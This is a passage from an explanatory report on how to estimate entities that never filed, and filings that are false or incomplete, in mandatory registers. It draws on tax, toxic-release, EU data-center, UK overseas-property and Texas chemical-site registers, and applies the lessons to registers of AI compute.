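# Missing entities and false filings in mandatory registers: estimating who never registered, and what it means for AI compute

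## Nonfiling and misreporting: what each is and how to measure it

A mandatory register is a list that a law or treaty requires certain entities to join, usually by filing information about themselves. For example, anyone whose income passes a set level must send the tax authority a return each year. Factories report what they release into the air and water, and in many countries companies must tell a public registry who owns them. A register of AI data centers would require operators to declare their sites and the computing capacity inside them.

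Mandatory registers depend on entities to report their own information, and this can go wrong in two ways. A factory may never file, or it may file every year and understate its emissions. An official can check understated figures against the factory's meters, but has no filing to check for a factory that never filed. Estimating what a register lacks therefore requires separate estimates of nonfiling and misreporting. It is easy to check only the existing filings and mistake the errors found there for everything the register lacks.

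### Who must file, and what counts as failing to

A register's obligated population is everyone the rule behind it requires to file, whether or not they do. For example, section 313 of a 1986 US law on emergency planning requires certain manufacturers, processors and users of listed toxic chemicals to report their releases every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but only for chemicals they handle in more than a threshold amount. A plant that exceeds no threshold is outside the obligated population and lawfully absent from the register.

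Within the obligated population, nonfiling means failing to file at all, and misreporting means filing false information. An incomplete filing omits something the form requires, so the entity is on the register but the needed fact is not. Auditors often use a broader term, completeness. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines it in *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) as the extent to which relevant records and fields are present and sufficiently filled in. That definition covers both a factory that never filed and one that skipped a box. An estimator has to separate the two, because anyone who opens the filing can see the skipped box, while a factory that never filed has no filing to check.

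None of these terms implies intent. EPA's *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (2017) allows no penalty reduction for a company that did not know the rule. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, lacks the data to separate willful noncompliance from honest mistakes. The estimator can also ignore motive, and must count some errors that the regulator excuses. EPA generally takes no action when a facility revises an old figure using information it did not have at the time, but the difference still belongs in the estimate because the old figure was wrong.

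An entity that files late is harder to classify, because it is a nonfiler the day after the deadline but on the register a year later. The IRS counts late filers as nonfilers, and the definition in *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), also includes them. EPA has a penalty that grows by the day for a form less than a year late, and a higher penalty for anything later. To keep its series comparable across years, *Estimating the Extent of Individual Income Tax Filing Noncompliance* (Langetieg, Payne and Plumley, 2018) treats any return that arrived more than two years after the end of the tax year as never filed. None of these cut-offs is clearly the right one, but an estimate needs a date attached, since the same register will look more complete a year after the deadline than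 a day after it. A nonfiler, then, is an obligated entity that had not filed by the stated date. Even this definition takes some care to apply. TIGTA found that the IRS had sent first notices in 4,918 cases to taxpayers who had already filed.

Entities below the threshold are not nonfilers, however much they emit in total, but an entity that wrongly believes it is below the threshold is one. EPA classes that mistake as a failure to report rather than an error in the data. Estimates should do the same, because the mistake leaves no filing to check. Some people also file when they don't have to. During the pandemic, many Americans with no duty to file sent in returns to claim stimulus payments. Anyone measuring compliance has to exclude such people from the count of filers, or coverage will look better than it is.

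Whether a missing filing counts as nonfiling or misreporting depends on what the register lists. Suppose a company files for four of its five sites. If the register lists sites, there are four filers and one nonfiler. If it lists companies, the company has filed but understated its total, which is misreporting. EPA counts by site and even by chemical, so a company that fails to report two chemicals at each of its three facilities has committed six violations. The missing emissions are the same however they are classified, so two people who disagree about which failure is larger may only have chosen different units. For factories and data centers, the site is probably the better unit, since inspectors visit sites and satellites photograph them.

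An entity that leaves the owner's name blank counts as a filer, but its filing is incomplete. If the register exists to show who owns things, that filing is about as useful as none, so anyone reporting coverage should also give the share of filings that contain the needed fact. A company that names a stand-in instead of the real owner has misreported. The same distinction applies to numbers. EPA treats a form with no release estimate as incomplete, but accepts a zero where zero is a reasonable estimate. If an analyst loads the blanks into a spreadsheet as zeros, incomplete filings will look like false ones.

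### Adding up what is missing

Where a register records a quantity, such as tons of a pollutant, dollars of tax or numbers of chips, the true total for the obligated population splits exactly:

true total = reported total + (true minus reported, summed over filers) + (true amount of nonfilers)

The middle term is the amount that misreporting hides, and the last is the amount that nonfiling hides. This breakdown assumes nothing about behavior, because each filer's reported amount plus the difference equals the true amount, and nonfilers reported nothing. It requires only that each obligated entity be either a filer or a nonfiler on a single date. Both terms are in the same unit, so an agency can publish them side by side, as the IRS (2024) does for the US tax gap, the tax that people owe and do not pay on time.

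The formula leaves out entities below the threshold, so an estimate that starts from a whole country's emissions needs another term for them. The middle term is also a net figure. If half the filers overstate by one unit and half understate by one, it is zero even though every filing is wrong. This cancellation doesn't distort the total, but it matters a good deal when judging whether a particular plant's filing is accurate.

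Coverage can be measured by count or by quantity. Count coverage is the share of obligated entities that filed. Quantity coverage is the share of the regulated quantity that belongs to entities that filed, based on their true amounts rather than the amounts they reported. For a register of owners, the quantity might be the value of their property.

Suppose 100 plants must file and 80 do. Each filer emits 10 units and reports 9, and each of the 20 nonfilers emits 1 unit. The reported total is 720. Misreporting leaves out 80 units and nonfiling leaves out 20, so the true total is 820. Count coverage is 80%, while quantity coverage is 97.6% (800 of 820 units). An official with a limited budget should inspect the plants that filed.

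Now let one of the nonfilers emit 400 units and leave everything else as it was.

| | Every nonfiler emits 1 unit | One nonfiler emits 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 720 | 720 |
| Hidden by misreporting | 80 | 80 |
| Hidden by nonfiling | 20 | 419 |
| True total | 820 | 1,219 |
| Count coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Quantity coverage | 97.6% | 65.6% |

Nonfiling now leaves more than five times as much unreported as misreporting does, so the official should look for the missing plant. But the filings and the count coverage are identical in the two columns.

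Nonfiling hides more than misreporting when r is greater than u × c / (1 − c), where c is count coverage, u is the fraction of their true emissions that filers leave out, and r is the size of the average nonfiler relative to the average filer. In the example, u is 0.1 and c is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.4, and nonfiling hides more if nonfilers average more than 4 units each, or 40% of the average filer's size. If 95 of the 100 plants had filed, the threshold would be 1.9, and nonfilers would have to average nearly twice the size of filers. Quantity coverage is c / (c + (1 − c) × r), which equals count coverage only when nonfilers are on average as large as filers. Which failure matters more therefore depends largely on r, which is usually the number that people know least about.

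Even with a full list of the nonfilers, a small random sample can't reliably estimate r. Suppose an inspector has the names of all 20 and visits five at random. Three times in four, the sample misses the plant that emits 400, and the inspector concludes that nonfiling hides 20 units. If the sample includes that plant, scaling up gives 1,616. These estimates average out to the true total of 419, but each one is far from it. When a few entities may hold most of the quantity, it makes more sense to look for the large ones individually and sample only the rest.

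Count coverage often has the easier numerator of the two measures, a count of required filings received, but its denominator has to come from another source. In Langetieg and colleagues' estimates for tax year 2010, a 7% larger denominator more than doubled the number of nonfilers. They counted 115.9 million required returns filed on time. With a denominator of 122.2 million from a Census Bureau survey, the filing rate was 94.8%, which implied 6.3 million nonfilers. With a denominator of 130.8 million from the IRS's own records, which include the forms that employers and banks file about other people's income, the rate was 88.6% and there were 14.9 million nonfilers.

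The survey figure was too low because people leave income out when they answer surveys, so fewer of them appear to have crossed the filing threshold. The researchers' corrections did not fully fix this. The survey gave a much better estimate of the filing rate when both the numerator and the denominator came from it, with 105.0 million returns out of 120.0 million, or 87.5%. Both counts were low by similar proportions, so most of the error canceled. The other rate was too high because it combined a nearly complete numerator with a denominator that was too low.

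### Why an audit of the filings leaves nonfilers out

In the example of the 100 plants, an auditor draws 20 of the 80 filings at random, visits those plants, and measures 10 units at each where the filing gave 9. Scaling up from 20 filings to 80 gives 80 hidden units, which is exactly the misreporting term. The estimate would also be 80 in the version with the 400-unit plant, or if there were no nonfilers at all, because the auditor can draw only plants that filed. Auditing all 80 filings would not reveal anything about the nonfilers either.

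The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that sampling recorded items will not detect omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omissions. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor starts from the company's shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the books. The standard classifies this problem as nonsampling risk, which can remain even after the auditor has examined every item. It also instructs auditors to project their findings onto the items from which they drew the sample, which does not justify applying the filers' 10% understatement to plants that never filed.

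According to GAO's data guide, tracing from source documents to the database finds missing records, while tracing from the database back to the documents finds records that are wrong or should not be there.

A register's equivalent of the shipping documents is a record that exists whether or not the entity files. According to TIGTA, the IRS uses two such records to find nonfilers: last year's returns, and reports of income from employers and other payers. Last year's returns reveal only people who have stopped filing. Someone who has never filed and works for cash appears in neither source.

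Because of this limit, the IRS estimates the two failures by unrelated methods. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) explains that the IRS estimates underreporting by individuals from random audits of roughly 14,000 returns a year, with extra weight on groups such as the self-employed, whose returns are often complicated. It estimates individual nonfiling by linking census survey answers on household income to tax records. The IRS has no reliable method for estimating corporate nonfiling and counts it as zero in the total. Anyone who estimates the total only from audits of filings also assumes that nonfiling is zero, usually without stating it.

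Audits can also miss undeclared income among the taxpayers they cover. The IRS corrects for this by comparing its examiners and estimating what all of them would have found had they been as successful as the best. GAO reports that the correction raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The corrected estimate could still be too low or too high. McDermott notes research suggesting that it misses a good deal of underreporting among the very rich, but also that the IRS does not remove audit findings that a supervisor's review or a taxpayer's appeal later reversed. Leaving them in could bias the estimate upward, and the correction can amplify that bias.

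An error of that size carries over into any estimate of nonfiling made by subtraction. Suppose an independent measurement puts the emissions of all 100 plants at 820 units. The reported total is 720, so nonfiling and misreporting together account for the missing 100. A perfect audit finds 80 units of understatement, and subtracting them leaves the correct 20 for nonfilers. If the auditors catch only half of the understatement, they report 40, and the subtraction assigns 60 units to nonfilers, three times the true amount, because it counts the 40 units the auditors missed as nonfiling.

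## Comparing filings with the number expected

The simplest estimate of nonfiling is also a subtraction, but it uses counts of entities instead of amounts. The estimator forecasts how many entities should file and subtracts the number that did. This requires no inspections or list of names, so it suits a new register about which little is known.

### Making the forecast

To forecast the number of filings, the estimator first writes down what the rule counts as one entity (a building, a site or a company), what size or activity triggers the duty to file, who is exempt, and the filing deadline. The estimator then finds a count of similar entities made without using the register. That source rarely applies the same criteria as the rule, so the estimator has to work out what share of its entries the rule covers, remove closed sites and duplicates, and add whatever the source tends to miss. Finally,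 the estimator counts the filings on the same terms, leaving out voluntary ones, and subtracts that count from the forecast.

The starting count can come from an industry census, a trade directory or a file of permits. A census is meant to include every establishment, but it usually records jobs and sales, not the thing the register regulates. The original rule for the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA register that section 313 created, covered only manufacturers with at least 10 employees. A census could show how many of those there were, but not how many handled enough of a listed chemical to have to report. A trade directory lists businesses that want customers, so it tends to miss facilities that a company runs for its own use. Permits often describe the equipment on a site, which helps determine whether the site meets a reporting threshold, but one site can hold several permits, and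 some permits are for buildings that were never built. Permit files may also miss some of the same facilities as the register, because an operator who ignores the duty to register may also ignore the duty to get a permit.

Any error in the forecast causes an equal error in the estimated number of nonfilers. Suppose 950 entities file and the forecast is 1,000, which implies 50 nonfilers. If 1,050 entities were actually obligated to file, there are 100 nonfilers, so a forecast about 5% too low has halved the estimate. If only 350 entities had filed, the same forecast error would have given an estimate of 650 nonfilers instead of 700. Subtracting filings from the forecast can therefore show that a register is missing most of its entities, but it is a poor way to estimate the number missing when they are only a few percent of the total.

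### Two figures for the Toxics Release Inventory

GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991) reported that at least 10,000 facilities had not submitted the required emissions reports, and that many small and medium-sized facilities did not know they had to. In testimony the same year, GAO distinguished these facilities from thousands of businesses outside manufacturing that were not required to report.

GAO's summaries of this work don't give the method behind its figure of "at least" 10,000 or the number of facilities it expected to file. Because the figure is round and given as a minimum, it probably came from a forecast rather than a list of named plants, but that is a guess. Without the expected number, nobody can convert the figure into a coverage rate or test it against another source. The figure also doesn't apply to later years, because the number of facilities required to file grew. According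 to GAO, an executive order brought in federal facilities in 1993, EPA added about 300 chemicals in 1994, and in 1996 EPA proposed adding industries outside manufacturing.

EPA was already looking for nonfilers in 1991. GAO found that the agency used its limited inspection resources to find them rather than to check the reports it had, so users had no assurance that the data were accurate. GAO recommended that EPA do more of both. EPA later issued guidance on where to look for nonfilers and began a survey of data quality at selected facilities.

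The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) measured late reporting in the same register. EPA freezes the data each October to prepare an annual analysis, and the auditors compared the pounds of chemicals in reports that arrived after the freeze with all the pounds that facilities reported. Late reports accounted for 70.3 million of the 15.2 billion pounds reported for 2013 to 2016, or less than half of 1%. The audit's full title describes the data as 99% complete, but that percentage leaves out facilities that never filed, so it cannot be compared with the 1991 figure for nonfiling.

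Neither number includes plants that never filed, so the 99% is the share of eventually reported releases that were reported in time. It would be the same however many plants never filed. The auditors stated that they did not examine whether facilities had met all reporting requirements or how unreported data affected the analysis.

The measured rate of late filing depends on whether it is based on facilities or pounds. For 2013, 5.4% of facilities filed at least one report after the October freeze, but those reports contained 0.4% of the pounds. Reports filed between the July deadline and the freeze contained about 5% of all pounds. EPA keeps lateness low partly by contacting facilities that filed the year before and have not yet filed again. Like the IRS's checks against last year's returns, these reminders miss anyone who has never filed.

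EPA's Office of Inspector General also found signs of misreporting. A factory that sends waste to a public sewage works reports how much of each chemical the works then releases. In the 2017 data, the office found more than 800 instances in which factories sent the same chemical to the same works but reported different percentages released. One factory reported that a works released 37% of its lead, while another reported 100% for the same works. They can't both be right, since the works treats all the lead in the same way.

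### The EU register of data centers

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, created a register much closer to one for AI computing. It requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand (roughly, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment) to report their energy use, water use and other indicators every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what they must report to a European database. They file directly or through a national scheme, and the first filings, for 2023, were due on September 15, 2024.

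The consulting firm EY and two research institutes, AIT and Borderstep, analyzed that first round for the Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, which the Commission published in July 2025. They counted 770 data centers that had reported by June 20, 2025, and estimated that the EU had 2,199, so about 35% had reported.

| | Estimated data centers | Reported | Rate |
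|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Six states with no usable data | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |
| All except Germany | 1,743 | 435 | 25% |

Germany supplied 44% of the filings, and without it the EU rate falls from 35% to 25%, so the 35% is a poor guide to a typical member state. The rate also depends heavily on the date of the count. The consultants name Germany among the countries that missed the deadline, and if they had closed the count before the German filings came in, the EU rate would have been 20%.

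Some of the missing filings are not the operators' fault. Estonia is one of the six states with no usable data, but three Estonian centers disclosed figures. The consultants left them out because the figures were ranges instead of exact numbers, so the subtraction counts these incomplete filings as missing. Ireland had trouble setting up the systems to collect the data. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) tells operators that they must report even if their country has not properly written the directive into national law, but an operator in such a country may not know where to send the report. The 35% therefore measures how much of the expected data reached the analysts, and the share of operators who complied could be higher.

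### Testing the 2,199 and the 770

No member state could give the consultants a full count of its own data centers. They took the denominator mainly from Data Center Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, and added information from national associations and other industry sources. The Commission's report acknowledges that the directory has gaps. In an example of the method, the report gives a different total for Germany, 529 data centers, from a rival directory, Cloudscene. With that denominator, Germany's rate is 63% instead of 73%.

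The directories are likely to miss enterprise data centers, which a company runs for its own use. A bank has little reason to advertise its server building, unlike a colocation company, which rents out space for other people's servers. Yet enterprise centers make up 29% of the filers. If the 2,199 included none of them, they should be left out of the 770 as well, and the rate would be about 25%. The true rate is probably higher, since the consultants did not rely on the directory alone.

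The other large problem is that the estimate of 2,199 covers data centers of every size, because the consultants found no source that separated those above 500 kW from those below. They say this prevented them from assessing the scheme's success rate more accurately. Many of the centers they counted as missing may have been too small to have to file.

The 770 filers also include small centers. Some reported voluntarily, and German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kW, so some German centers had to report under national law but not under the directive. According to the report, 608 of the 770 had more than 500 kW, and the other 21% were below that level. But its breakdown by size lists only 101 centers between 100 and 500 kW, or 13%. Most of the remaining 61 probably reported no capacity, and the report seems to count them as small. The consultants also cite missing capacity figures to explain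 why only 39 of the 85 Dutch filers appear as larger than 500 kW. The number of filers above the EU threshold of 500 kW is therefore between 608 and 669.

Removing the small centers from the numerator alone would repeat the mismatch that distorted the tax filing rates in the previous section. Both numbers have to lose them. If s is the share of the 2,199 that is below 500 kW, and the list misses no obligated center, then

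coverage = 608 / (2,199 × (1 − s))

If none of the listed centers are below the threshold (s = 0), coverage is 28%. If 40% are below it, 1,319 had to file and coverage is 46%. If the list also misses 700 enterprise centers that should have filed, the number that had to file rises to 2,019 and coverage falls to 30%. The two errors bias the coverage estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

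Still, most of the data centers that should have been in the register by June 2025 probably weren't. For half the obligated centers to have filed, about 45% of the listed centers would have to be below the threshold, or about 40% if every center with an empty capacity field was above it. The list would also have to include every obligated center, which is unlikely for a voluntary directory. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of the share that filed any more exact than "a quarter to a half".

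Differences in what counts as one data center add noise. Uptime Institute (2025), an organization that certifies data centers, learned that one colocation operator had combined nine sites into one report. A comparison with a directory that lists each site would show one filer and eight nonfilers, though the operator had reported on all nine.

Two newer totals disagree, and neither should serve as a denominator for filings about 2023, because the industry has grown since then. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) gives almost 2,800 operating facilities in the EU. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a database that journalists and their partners built from commercial sources, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. It covers about 2,900 centers in 32 countries, but about 800 of these are only planned, which leaves roughly 2,100 active. The EU total is a third larger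 than this active total even though it covers fewer countries, so the two projects must be counting different things.

### False and missing values in the same register

Many of the centers that filed reported implausible or incomplete data. One of the consultants' tests used full load hours, the number of hours a center would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher figure is impossible. The result fell outside the expected range at 183 centers, typically above 8,760 or below 50. The consultants call 76.8% of filers reliable overall and count 151 as potentially unreliable. The 151 can't include every center with a suspect value, because 183 failed this test alone. The consultants also treated some missing values as unreliable, so their counts mix incomplete filings with false ones.

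These tests catch only gross errors. An operator who understated energy use by 10% would pass all of them.

A few wrong values can badly distort a total. The average installed IT power in the first round was 17,075 kW, while the median was 1,287 kW. If 17,075 kW is a simple average over the roughly 700 centers that reported a capacity, their total was about 12,000 MW. Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* cites an EUDCA industry estimate of 10,539 MW for all of Europe in 2023. A register with perhaps a third of the EU's data centers would then list more capacity than the estimate for the whole continent, and quantity coverage calculated from its total would exceed 100%. Some operators probably entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, or made a similar mistake.

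Nonfiling could still easily hide more energy use than misreporting does. By the formula in the previous section, if coverage is 35% and filers leave out 10% of their energy use, nonfilers need to be only about 5% as large as filers for this to happen, or 10% as large if coverage is 50%. Small centers that are required to file would meet either minimum.

### Later rounds

The second round of filings, for 2024, was due in May 2025. The Netherlands publishes its filings center by center, so it is the best place to see whether reporting improved. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counted 104 Dutch centers, 24 more than in the first round. That is 36% of the 289 centers listed by Cloudscene, 54% of the 194 listed by Data Center Map and 57% of the 184 counted by the Dutch Data Center Association. The choice of total can therefore change the reporting rate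 by 21 percentage points, while the 24 extra filings add at most 13.

Many of the Dutch filings were also incomplete. Uptime Institute found that 27% of the centers gave no figures for total and IT energy use, and that these centers had 48% of the reported floor space. On average, they were about two and a half times as large as the centers that did give figures. If energy use follows floor space, nearly half of the filers' energy use was missing from the register. By the formula, at 54% coverage, nonfilers would have to average at least 55% of a filer's size to account for more missing energy use than this. The Dutch register may therefore have lost as much information to incomplete filings as to nonfiling, and a comparison of counts would not detect that loss.

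Confidentiality explains some of the gaps. In its earlier briefing, Uptime Institute reported that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrect forms for their own Dutch data centers. It also reported that at least two very large cloud companies had told colocation operators to keep all reporting data confidential for buildings they occupied as the only tenant. Other tenants refused to hand over data about their servers, arguing that the law did not require them to provide it. The colocation operator must report that information but has no way to obtain or check it. Uptime Institute recommended requiring tenants to report directly.

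Operators also seem to risk little by not reporting. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting across the EU. A third round was due in May 2026.

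Outside the Netherlands, the public sees mostly totals and averages. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample. They describe the response as stonewalling and have started a legal challenge. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for individual data centers above 500 kW. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027. If centers display their labels publicly, outsiders could begin to see which large sites have no label.

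Because of secrecy, most outside researchers can for now only subtract one total from another. The difference doesn't show which centers are missing or how large they are, and a directory's omissions can cancel out its surplus of small sites without anyone noticing. If researchers had names and addresses, they could check each site in a directory against the register, much as others have done for the UK's register of overseas property owners.

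## Matching a register against independent lists

Matching a register against an independent list identifies missing entities by name, while subtracting one total from another only counts them. An independent list covers the same kind of entity but was made by someone else or for another purpose. The analyst looks up each of its entries in the register. This takes more work than subtraction, but a regulator can then contact each entity that seems to be missing and find out whether it should have filed. In the cases below, the share of apparent nonfilers that were real ranged from most to almost none.

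### From two lists to a set of names

The independent list should come from a source in which entities have their own reasons to appear. For example, a company that does not want to name its owners may still want its property in the land records, because the records protect its title.

The next step is record linkage, deciding which entries on the two lists refer to the same entity. This is easy if both lists use the same identification numbers. If they don't, the analyst has to compare names and addresses, which vary in spelling and go out of date. Analysts often use fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are nearly identical. If the matching rule is too strict, a company that filed under a slightly different name will look like a nonfiler, and if it is too loose, a real nonfiler may be linked to another company's filing and missed.

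Entries without a match are only candidate nonfilers. The analyst removes those with a lawful reason to be absent, such as closed sites or sites below the reporting threshold. The analyst then draws a random sample of the rest and searches the register for each one by hand. If 10 of 100 are on the register, about 10% of the remaining candidates are false nonfilers. The analyst also checks a separate sample of the matched pairs to estimate how many links are wrong, and reports the candidates' names so that the entities can dispute being listed.

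Suppose 1,000 sites must file and 900 do. An independent list contains 800 of the sites, of which 760 filed and 40 did not. If the linkage fails to match 5% of the 760 filers to their filings, the analyst will count those 38 sites as nonfilers along with the 40 real ones. Nearly half of the 78 apparent nonfilers will then be sites that filed. The other 60 nonfilers are on neither the register nor the list, so better linkage cannot find them.

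A thorough hand search would cut the 78 candidates to the 40 real nonfilers. The names would then be correct, but 40 is a worse estimate of the true 100 than 78 was, because the false nonfilers had offset some of the hidden ones. The count from a cleaned list is therefore a minimum. Estimating the full number requires statistical methods, some of which also correct for linkage error.

Linkage errors are most harmful when compliance is high. A false nonfiler is an entity that filed but wasn't matched to its filing, so when many entities filed and few didn't, matching can easily flag more false nonfilers than real ones.

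### Overseas owners of property in England and Wales

The UK created its Register of Overseas Entities in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, to reveal the beneficial owners of foreign companies that own British property, meaning the people who ultimately profit from those companies or control them. Companies House, which keeps the UK's company records, runs the register. Overseas entities that already owned property had until January 31, 2023 to register and name their beneficial owners. In England and Wales, the duty covers only property acquired since the start of 1999.

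HM Land Registry, which records who owns land in England and Wales, publishes a list of properties it knows to have an overseas owner. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, matched that list against the register as it stood on August 1, 2023. The two shared no identification number, so the researchers used fuzzy matching on company names. They found no match for 5,500 owners on the land list.

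The researchers then estimated how many of the 5,500 had broken the rule. About 300 had acquired their property before 1999, so they did not have to register. Companies House told them that about 800 entities had sold all their land before the deadline. Those entities had to file a statement, but the published register leaves them out, and the land list may still have shown some of them as owners.

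To estimate how many matches they had missed, the researchers picked 100 unmatched owners at random and searched the register for them by hand, using the country of incorporation and other details as well as the name. They found 13. Scaled up to all the unmatched owners, that is about 700 missed matches (95% confidence interval: 400 to 1,100).

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with no match | 5,500 | 5,500 |
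| Acquired before 1999 | −300 | −300 |
| Sold their land | −800 | 0 |
| Missed matches | −1,100 | −300 |
| Failed to register | 3,400 | 4,900 |

The inputs are rounded, so the first column is off by 100, and the upper bound allows for slightly fewer missed matches than the interval does. By this calculation, 12% to 17% of the overseas entities owning property in England and Wales had failed to register, so count coverage was 83% to 88%.

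The true figure could lie outside that range. Advani and colleagues could not count companies that had dissolved while still listed as owners, and excluding those would lower the number of nonfilers. Correcting wrong links would raise it, but a sample of unmatched owners can't reveal them. The researchers also couldn't test the linkage by counting registered entities with no match on the land list, because some of those own land only in Scotland or Northern Ireland and others registered before completing a purchase.

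The nonfilers held 9,000 to 13,000 properties, or 6% to 9% of the total. Since they made up 12% to 17% of the entities, the average nonfiler owned a little under half as many properties as the average filer. This is one of the few cases in which a match gives a value for r, the relative size of nonfilers. This value is based on the number of properties, with a garage counting the same as a mansion, so r could be quite different if measured by value in dollars.

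### Why most of the owners stayed hidden

Registration did not always reveal a property's real owner to the public. The London School of Economics (LSE) summarized the study in *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023). The public could not identify the real owners of 109,000 of the 152,000 properties, or just over 70%. The owners of 15,000 properties (10%) were missing from the register, and the owners of 39,000 (25%) had registered without giving essential information. For about 55,000 more, the authorities had the information but did not publish it.

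Advani and colleagues attribute most of this to the law itself. Trusts are the largest cause, affecting 69,000 properties. Companies House automatically withholds what it learns about a trust, and an overseas entity that is itself the trustee doesn't have to tell Companies House about the trust. For 17,000 properties, no part of government receives that information.

Another cause is that shareholders need to be named only if they own more than 25% of a company. Five people who each own 20% can all lawfully stay off the register, however valuable the company's property.

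LSE attributes 87% of the missing or unpublished information to the law itself and only 6% to 9% to rule-breaking. The 87% is a share of the 109,000 properties with hidden owners, but the 6% to 9% appears to be a share of all 152,000 properties. As a share of the 109,000, failure to register accounts for 8% to 12%.

The 87% is also probably too high, because it includes every hidden owner whose company did register, and some of those filings may be false. About 2,300 entities named no beneficial owner, and most of them declared that they had identified none. A regulated professional must verify the owners an entity names, but not a statement that there are none. The study had no way to measure false filings. However, trusts alone affect 63% of the properties with hidden owners, and the law withholds trust information even when every filing is honest, so the conclusion that the law hides more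 owners than nonfiling does still seems sound.

The government disputed the researchers' standard. It argued that the register exists to identify the owners of the overseas entity, who may not be the people who benefit from the property, and that only public agencies need to see information about trusts. Even by that narrower standard, Advani and colleagues found essential information missing for about 38% of the entities within the law's scope.

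### The count at the deadline, and the register since

Published counts of the entities missing at the January 2023 deadline range from 6,773 to about 18,000. According to Startup Overseas' *40% of UK Overseas Entities have failed to register their beneficial ownership*, the government announced that 19,510 of 32,440 entities had declared their owners in time. That leaves 12,930 missing.

If the total of 32,440 is right, there can't have been 18,000 nonfilers. The larger count most likely includes entities that registered without revealing an owner, and so combines nonfiling with incomplete filing. The smaller count implies about 6,200 more registrations than the government announced, probably because it treats pending applications to Companies House as registrations. The register did grow quickly afterward, to 28,897 entities by August.

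Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (September 2023) gave a compliance rate of around 90%, with just over 29,000 entities registered. Dividing 29,000 by the expected total of 32,440 gives 89%, so the official rate probably came from subtracting registrations from that same total. The official rate covers the whole UK, and its count of registered entities may include some that registered before they owned any UK property. Even so, it is only a few percentage points above the 83% to 88% found by matching.

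More recent evidence is about enforcement. Scottish Financial News' *Register of Overseas Entities* reports that Companies House had collected only 14 of the 444 fines it had issued since January 2023. In *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026), Companies House says that analysts flag suspicious ownership patterns and pass them to other agencies, and that this has helped the tax authority find possible noncompliance.

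In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that Companies House had identified no cases of beneficial-ownership noncompliance during 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Companies* (2026). That figure depends on how hard the agency looked, and doesn't show how many entities were still missing or had filed false information. In 2023, Advani and colleagues recommended random compliance checks, which would measure the rate of noncompliance.

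A bill before Parliament in 2023 required overseas entities to give Companies House the official number of each property they own, which would let the agency match the two lists exactly. The government planned to keep those numbers off the public register, so outside researchers would still have to compare names.

### The Texas explosion and the US chemical registers

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer storage site in West, Texas set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed at least 14 people and injured more than 200. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) required sites holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals to report them under its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program, but it had no filing from this one.

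Other authorities did know about the site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*, the company had reported its chemicals, including 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, to EPA and the state of Texas in 2012.

The site may not have been a nonfiler, because the DHS rule counted ammonium nitrate fertilizer only if it was in transportable containers such as bags or tank cars. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) reports that DHS did not visit the site after the explosion and did not know how the company had stored its stock, so DHS could not tell whether the rule applied. DHS later compared its register with Texas records and sent letters to 106 other sites. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria for filing.

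For Texas, GAO matched sites by name and zip code across the DHS register and two state lists. It found 189 sites with ammonium nitrate, of which only 52 had filed with DHS. PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight of U.S. chemical plants* reported that the federal list lacked as many as two-thirds of the storage sites in state records, and gave noncompliance as one possible reason. GAO warned that the differences do not necessarily indicate noncompliance, because each list has its own reporting rules. One Texas list has no minimum quantity, while the other generally starts at 10,000 pounds and exempts fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer. GAO did not have the data to tell which of the 137 sites without a DHS filing had to file.

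The state lists had gaps too. According to GAO, 28 of the 52 Texas sites on the DHS register were on neither state list. In Alabama, 34 of the 71 sites that had filed with DHS were missing from the state list, and 20 of the 57 sites on the state list were missing from the DHS register. An analyst who used any one of these lists as the full population would have missed many sites.

MPR News' *Terror fears keep toxic plants hidden from public* (2013) reports that state records showed at least 60 sites with about as much ammonium nitrate as the Texas site, or more. Associated Press reporters contacted 20 of them, and three companies disputed the records.

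DHS also ran a larger match for other chemicals in 2013. It compared its register with EPA data and notified about 3,300 sites that they might have failed to file. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) reports the outcome.

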